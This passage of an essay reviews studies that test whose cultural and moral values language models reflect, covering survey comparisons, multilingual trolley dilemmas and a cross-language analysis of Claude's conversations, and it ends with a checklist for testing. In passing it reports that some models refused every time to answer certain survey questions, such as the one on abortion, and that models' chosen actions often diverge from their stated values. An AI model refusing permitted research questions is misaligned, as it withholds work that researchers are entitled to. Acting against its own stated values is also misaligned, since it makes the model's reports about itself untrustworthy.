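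A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does. Suppose a woman asks whether to take her father in, and 50% of people in her country would say yes, 30% would accept a care home and 20% would say that the duty falls on her because she is a woman. The model would give that last answer, a prejudice, as advice to one in five women who asked, and two sisters who asked separately might get opposite instructions. The same spread of answers would be useful to a researcher who wanted to predict a survey, or to a government that wanted to know how many people would object to a new law on family care. Ordinary training on preferences tends to destroy this spread because it rewards the model for giving the highest-scoring answer every time. Sorensen and colleagues found some evidence of this effect.

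The rescue robot has fewer options because it cannot set out several reasonable answers to two people under the rubble. Adapting to a named community would mean following a local rule, and matching the population's answers would mean obeying a randomly chosen respondent. A chatbot has more time, so it can ask the woman what her father wants and whether her brothers could share the work before it advises her.

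## Testing whose values a machine has learned

A developer who adapts a model for Singapore or Mexico needs to know whose values it had to begin with and whether the adaptation worked. In the standard test, researchers give the model a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered, then check whose answers are most similar to the model's. In a variant, they ask the model to predict how an average person in a given country would answer, which tests how well it can describe other people's values. A model could pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might predict exactly how Moroccans rate a statement about purity, but still answer as an American would when a Moroccan asks for advice.

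### Comparing a model's answers with people's

Ratings are hard to compare because some people give high numbers to everything. Suppose a model and two people each rate how well three statements describe them, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Model | Ana | Bo |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't bear to see anyone suffer | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| I stand by my own group | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| I defer to my elders | 4 | 1 | 5 |

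Ana gives low ratings throughout, but she has the same priorities as the model, with care first and the other two tied for second. Bo has the opposite priorities.

*Cosine similarity* treats each set of ratings as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For two lists of ratings *a* and *b*, it is

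(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

With the unadjusted ratings, the model's similarity is 0.973 to Ana and 0.978 to Bo, so the test wrongly matches it to Bo. Both scores are close to 1 because every rating is positive.

Researchers therefore standardise the ratings first. They subtract each respondent's average from that respondent's ratings, then divide the results by the respondent's standard deviation. The model and Ana both end up with 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, while Bo has −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. The model's similarity is 1 to Ana and −1 to Bo. This similarity is the ordinary correlation between two respondents' ratings. But standardising discards the overall level of the ratings. If Ana really does care less about all three things than the model's ratings imply, this comparison can't show it.

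*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether models made in China have the values of Chinese people. The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They asked the questions in English and in Chinese, and in each language they told the models they were Chinese, told them they were American, or gave them no nationality. Each model answered 20 times under each of the six conditions. The researchers then compared each model's average answers with the answers of individual people, about 500 from each country for the first questionnaire and more than 2,000 from each for the second.

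All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the models made in China. On the moral questionnaire the gap was about 0.18, and a model's country of origin made no detectable difference. Similarity rose slightly when the language of the questions matched the participants' nationality, by about 0.04 on the World Values Survey and 0.02 on the moral questionnaire. Telling the model that it had the participants' nationality had about the same effect.

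The researchers removed one topic at a time and recalculated the similarities to see where the American lean came from. On the moral questionnaire, it came from statements about care, which the models and the Americans rated higher than any others, while the Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify than the Chinese did, and found corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits harder to justify. Removing authority, the value closest to deference to elders, made the American lean stronger. A developer who saw only the overall score might therefore try to make a model more deferential, even though the difference lay mostly elsewhere.

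Some details are less certain. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused every time to answer certain World Values Survey questions, such as the one about abortion, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis of that survey. The average Chinese answers to the moral questionnaire were also slightly more like those of individual Americans than those of individual Chinese people, so any model that gave middling answers might look slightly American. But Haslett and colleagues found that each of the 20 models leaned substantially further towards American answers than the Chinese average did, so middling answers can't explain most of the lean.

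Researchers can only guess why models learn the values they do, because companies keep their training data secret. About half of the text on the internet is in English, and some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones. Developers also train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is much the same as the moral value of care.

Han and Liu found a larger effect of language in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*. They asked four models 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and the answers depended more on the language than on the model. Both findings can be true, because changing the language can alter a model's answers a great deal without moving them towards those of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found something similar in a multilingual model,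 whose moral judgments varied with the language but still fitted Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries best. The variation did not preserve the differences between countries.

The Economist ran a similar test, giving the World Values Survey to 25 newer frontier models, according to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the magazine's article. On Inglehart and Welzel's map, most of them landed in the corner for secular and self-expression values, far from most of the world's populations. The models were also far from each other. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were neighbours at the self-expression extreme, so here too an American and a Chinese model gave similar answers. Newer models evidently still have the secular, individualistic lean that researchers first noticed in older ones.

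### Asking a model what other people value

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the largest test of the second kind. The full paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate the statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, then compared the models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people.

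*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers put each question to the models ten times and adjusted the human answers to fit each country's mix of ages and sexes. For each country, they then combined the errors on the six values into a single distance, calculated in the same way as Dao-Sy and colleagues' error score. For example, a model that was off by half a point on every value would have a distance of √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.2.

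The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how strongly people in the United States, Canada and Australia hold moral values overall, and underestimated it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care and authority in Western countries, and underestimated equality and purity in most countries. The error on authority runs against the stereotype that Westerners have little respect for their elders.

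Zewail and colleagues checked whether the result held in two ways. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, such as Arabic and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. They also used another questionnaire, based on Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, with data from 63 countries. The models underestimated non-Western populations in both tests.

This test keeps the overall level of the ratings, which Haslett and colleagues removed, so some of the error may come from how people use the scale rather than from their values. If Nigerians choose 5 more readily than Swedes do, a model that doesn't account for this will mispredict their answers and make Nigerians seem less moral than they say they are, even if it represents their values correctly. The participants also answered online, and may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world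 than their compatriots.

The study's main limit is that the researchers questioned the models in 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced all three with much more capable ones. In an article for La Nación, the researchers write that nobody yet knows whether newer models make the same errors, or whether the errors appear outside questionnaires. For now, the study is a good reason not to trust a simulated panel of Moroccans until somebody has compared its answers with those of real Moroccans, but developers can't use it to estimate how far wrong this year's models would be.

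### Rescue dilemmas in 107 languages

Neither kind of questionnaire asks about the two people under the rubble. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* by putting the Moral Machine's dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. Their dataset is MultiTP, which Dao-Sy and colleagues later used to test persona prompting. Jin's team wrote 460 short English texts, each describing a driverless car with failed brakes and two groups of possible victims, and translated them with Google Translate. They presented every dilemma with the groups in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

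Models often don't give a clear answer to such questions, so the researchers wrote the start of the answer, up to "it should save", and had the model finish the sentence. This forces a choice, as the original website did, and has the same drawback.

The researchers scored each model by its distance from people on six preferences, as Dao-Sy and colleagues later did. Scores can range from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.55. GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o Mini came last with 1.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, and a model that scores 0.6 is still off by about 24 percentage points on a typical preference.

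Jin and colleagues give exact figures on age only for the Llama family, averaged over all the languages.

| Model | Share of age dilemmas in which it saved the younger side |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.7% |

The two best models were very close to the people who played the Moral Machine, who saved the younger side about 74.5% of the time. Llama 3 8B had the third-best overall score of the 19 models, but its choices barely depended on age, and it saved the younger side at a rate more than 20 percentage points below the human one. DISCA also had a good overall score despite a large error on age.

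Of the 19 models, those with poor overall scores generally had strong preferences about gender, age and fitness. The worst models saved the young more consistently than people do. GPT-4o Mini, for instance, tended to save the same kind of person nearly every time.

This may not be a fault. Suppose one model always saves the younger side, and another does so in a random 74.5% of cases, matching the human rate. The second gets a perfect score on age, and the first is off by 25.5 points. But the first agrees with 74.5% of human decisions, while the second agrees with only 0.745² + 0.255², or 62%. The score rewards a model for reproducing the spread of human opinion, which is useful for predicting a survey, but a city that has adopted a rule wants its robots to follow it every time.

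The models' answers changed considerably with the language, but the pattern did not resemble the differences between human cultures. When the researchers grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's answers, English was in a group with Arabic, Chinese and Korean, and German was in one with Bengali, Persian and Swahili. These groups do not match the Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern branches. Part of the variation may come from the translations. Paid volunteers checked them in 44 languages, often with only one person per language, and rated a few poorly, including Polish and Amharic. A language is also a poor stand-in for a country, since Mexicans and Spaniards would get the same dilemmas in the same words.

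Jin and colleagues did not find that models did worse in languages with fewer speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This is good news for speakers of small languages, but it is surprising given the Western lean found with the questionnaires. The results may differ because the questionnaires cover subjects such as sex and religion, on which countries disagree widely, while people nearly everywhere give similar answers about whom a car should spare.

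The models in MultiTP are all at least two years old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still use the dilemmas. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, from 2025, reports average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for successive versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and other models, which can be compared directly with the human figure of 0.49 for sparing the young. The 2026 work by Dao-Sy and colleagues compares models with people country by country. But developers release new models faster than researchers can publish, so anyone who wants to know about a particular model will have to run the dilemmas on it themselves.

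### Stories and ordinary conversations

People rarely learn morality from questionnaires, and they rarely ask chatbots to fill one in. Two recent tests use more natural material.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked models for the morals of stories. One reader of the tale of Guo Ju, who nearly buries his son to feed his mother, might conclude that a good son gives up everything for his parents, and another that a duty can become monstrous if nobody limits it. Wu and Piper collected story morals that people had written in 14 pairings of a language and a culture, and compared them with the models' answers. They measured how similar the meanings were, asked people which morals they preferred, and sorted the morals by the values they expressed.

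GPT-4o and Gemini did well on the first two comparisons. Their morals were close in meaning to the human ones, and people preferred the models' morals. They did badly on the third because their morals varied much less from language to language and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values. The models would have passed a test of one answer at a time, because the lack of less common readings shows only across the whole collection. Community Alignment found the same narrowness in models' answers to ordinary requests.

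Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines what a chatbot does in use. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which people had given Claude a subjective task, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. Claude itself labelled each conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values. A statistical program then looked for values that tended to occur together and arranged them along four axes:

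- deference to what the user wants, or caution about risks
- warmth, or rigor
- depth, or brevity
- candor about its own uncertainty, or getting the task done

The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, to separate the model's values from the subject of the conversation. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example that the same business plan might seem better to someone who asked Claude about it in Hindi than to someone who asked in Russian.

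A woman who asks whether she must take in her elderly father could have a similar experience. In Arabic she might get more sympathy and more support for whatever she already planned, and in English more warnings. (Deference here means going along with the user, so it could favour the daughter's wishes over her father's.)

These differences are real but modest. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation. Using Claude to label its own conversations is also a weakness, since a model that misreads politeness in Arabic would misread it in its own answers. Anthropic did not compare the results with what speakers of each language want. The study can show that Claude treats people differently in different languages, but only Arabic speakers could say whether they welcome the extra warmth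 or feel patronized by it. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable.

### When the wording changes the result

All these tests assume that a model has fairly stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether a model's apparent culture stays the same when the format of the questions changes, whether a model that resembles a country on some issues also resembles it on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model answer like the people of a given country. Leading models did poorly on all three tests. Small choices of method could change the conclusion, so a careless or selective researcher could make the same model look close to a culture or far from it.

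Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a change as trivial as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold.

That seems too sweeping a verdict on the whole field. Jin and colleagues found that most of their models gave the same answer at least 94% of the time when the two options were swapped. When they reworded the opening of each dilemma in five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five versions produced the same answer in 75.9% of cases. The remaining quarter is a lot for a machine that makes decisions about lives, but the answers are not random. Researchers can also average over many wordings, which removes accidental effects but not a bias that all the wordings share.

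People are sensitive to wording too, as Bigman and Gray's surveys showed, so a fair comparison needs to give people and machines the same wording. Tests based on the Moral Machine don't do this, because the human visitors clicked on pictures while the models read text.

The instability matters more when the researcher is looking for a smaller difference. Chinese visitors to the Moral Machine saved the younger side in roughly 71% of dilemmas and Americans in 76%. To tell which group a model resembles, a researcher must measure how often it saves the younger side to within about 2.5 points, which takes about 1,150 independent dilemmas about age. MultiTP has 460 dilemmas per language for all six preferences together. Even with enough dilemmas, a rewording that moved the model's answers by five points could make a model that matched the Americans match the Chinese instead. The questionnaire results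 are safer because the gaps are bigger. Haslett and colleagues found the same lean on two surveys, in two languages and under three personas, and the labels on the options seem unlikely to explain all of that.

### Answers and conduct

A model that gives the right answers may still behave differently when somebody relies on it. The woman in Osaka could agree that all lives have equal worth and then choose the child, and a model may be no more consistent. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues asked models how far they agreed with a value in a particular country and situation, then had them choose between actions that expressed the value and actions that went against it. The models' choices often didn't match the values they had stated. The models still only picked actions from a list, so they may act differently in real use.

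A rescue robot can also go wrong at steps outside its language model. The model might correctly state that the younger person should be rescued first, while the robot's camera system mistakes a small adult for a child, or its route planner always sends it to the nearer voice. No questionnaire would detect either problem. The most convincing test would be a simulated earthquake in which the whole robot has to act, with victims of different ages in varying places and no hint that anyone is testing its ethics. Ng and Kasneci's audit of robots is a step in this direction.

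Questionnaires still have advantages. They are inexpensive and quick to repeat, and unlike simulations, they allow comparison with tens of thousands of people. Answering questions is also most of what a chatbot does. A model that answers a researcher's question by saying that children need not house their parents will probably give users a similar answer, though confirming this requires looking at real conversations, as Anthropic did.

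### Whom the average leaves out

Most of these tests compare a model's answer with a country's average answer. Suppose 70% of people in a country strongly agree that children must house their elderly parents, and rate the statement 5, while the other 30% strongly disagree and rate it 1. The average is 3.8, so a model that answers 4 scores very well, although nobody in the country holds that view. Similarly, if young people outnumber old people, a robot could get an excellent score while ignoring what old people think about their own rescue.

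The remedy is to compare the model with groups and with the whole spread of answers. Haslett and colleagues partly did this by using individual participants, and found that the Chinese average was a poor guide to Chinese people. But finer comparisons soon run short of respondents. A sample of 1,000 adults may contain only a few people over 80 from any one minority. If researchers asked a model to play those people instead, they would be assuming that it could represent them accurately, which is what they wanted to test.

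### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

The philosopher Travis LaCroix and the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni make a more basic objection in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2022). A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers and a way of scoring. It works for recognizing cats because people agree on which photographs show a cat. A benchmark for ethics would need moral questions with known answers, but philosophers disagree about the answers and about whether there are any moral facts. If researchers use popular opinion as the answer key, they measure agreement with popular opinion. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that a benchmark cannot measure how ethical a machine is. They prefer to speak of values, because people then have to say *whose* values they mean.

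The objection mostly doesn't apply to the tests in this section, because they specify whose values they measure. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) calls the World Values Survey and a similar survey by the Pew Research Center "a rigorous benchmark" for comparing models with human judgments, and a model can be factually right or wrong about what those judgments are. Jin and colleagues state that the Moral Machine data only describe what people chose, and that a higher score for a given culture may or may not be desirable.

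Problems arise when developers treat the score as a target. In a country where most people say that homosexuality can never be justified, a model gets a better score by agreeing with them. Training it to agree would make it more representative, but might well make it worse. Further testing can't settle whether the model is worse, so the developer needs a moral argument of the kind that Wong or Gabriel offers.

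LaCroix and Luccioni are less persuasive about extreme cases. Ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies contain almost no exception to the judgment that it is good to help relatives and return favours. A machine that advised people to abandon their parents for fun would fail by any available standard, and a developer doesn't have to settle metaethics before testing for that. A critic can answer that agreement doesn't make a judgment true, and that nearly everyone once accepted slavery. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that a machine's values are sound, but the test is still worth running because it can detect some serious failures. Careful people disagree about how to choose between one young stranger and one old one, so there is no agreed answer to check the machine against. In such cases a test can establish only whether the machine follows the rule that somebody chose for it.

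### A checklist for testing a machine

Before running anything, the developer should write down the intended rule, the people it is meant to represent and the results that would count as failure. Otherwise she will be tempted to report whichever format gives the best score.

What to vary:

- The wording, the order of the options and their labels. Some questions should have no fixed options at all.
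- The answers on offer. Each dilemma should appear with and without the possibility of treating both people equally, and she should count refusals instead of discarding them.
- The language and the stated country, separately, so that she can tell their effects apart. Native speakers should check every translation.
- The facts of the case, such as whether the old person is a parent or a stranger, active or bedridden, and how long each victim can expect to live.
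- The task. The same conflict should come up as a survey question, as a request for advice and as a decision in a simulation.
- The version of the model. Anthropic found differences even between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so old results don't carry over to an update.

What to compare the machine with:

- People who recently answered the same questions in the same words, preferably people whom the machine will serve.
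- The spread of their answers as well as the average, with separate figures for old people and for minorities.
- A second sample of the same people. If two human samples differ by four points, no model can be expected to do better than that.
- Simple alternatives, such as the model before adaptation, the model with a different country's profile, and a program that ignores age.

Results that would show failure:

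- Rewording the questions changes the answers by more than the gap between the countries she wants to tell apart.
- The profile of the wrong country improves the score about as much as the right one. This came close to happening with DISCA.
- The overall score improves while the answers about age get worse.
- The machine matches the national average but is far from the views of the old people it might leave behind.
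- It states the chosen rule correctly and breaks it in the simulation.
- It ever ignores a victim altogether, or does anything else that the rule forbids outright. A good average elsewhere doesn't make up for this.
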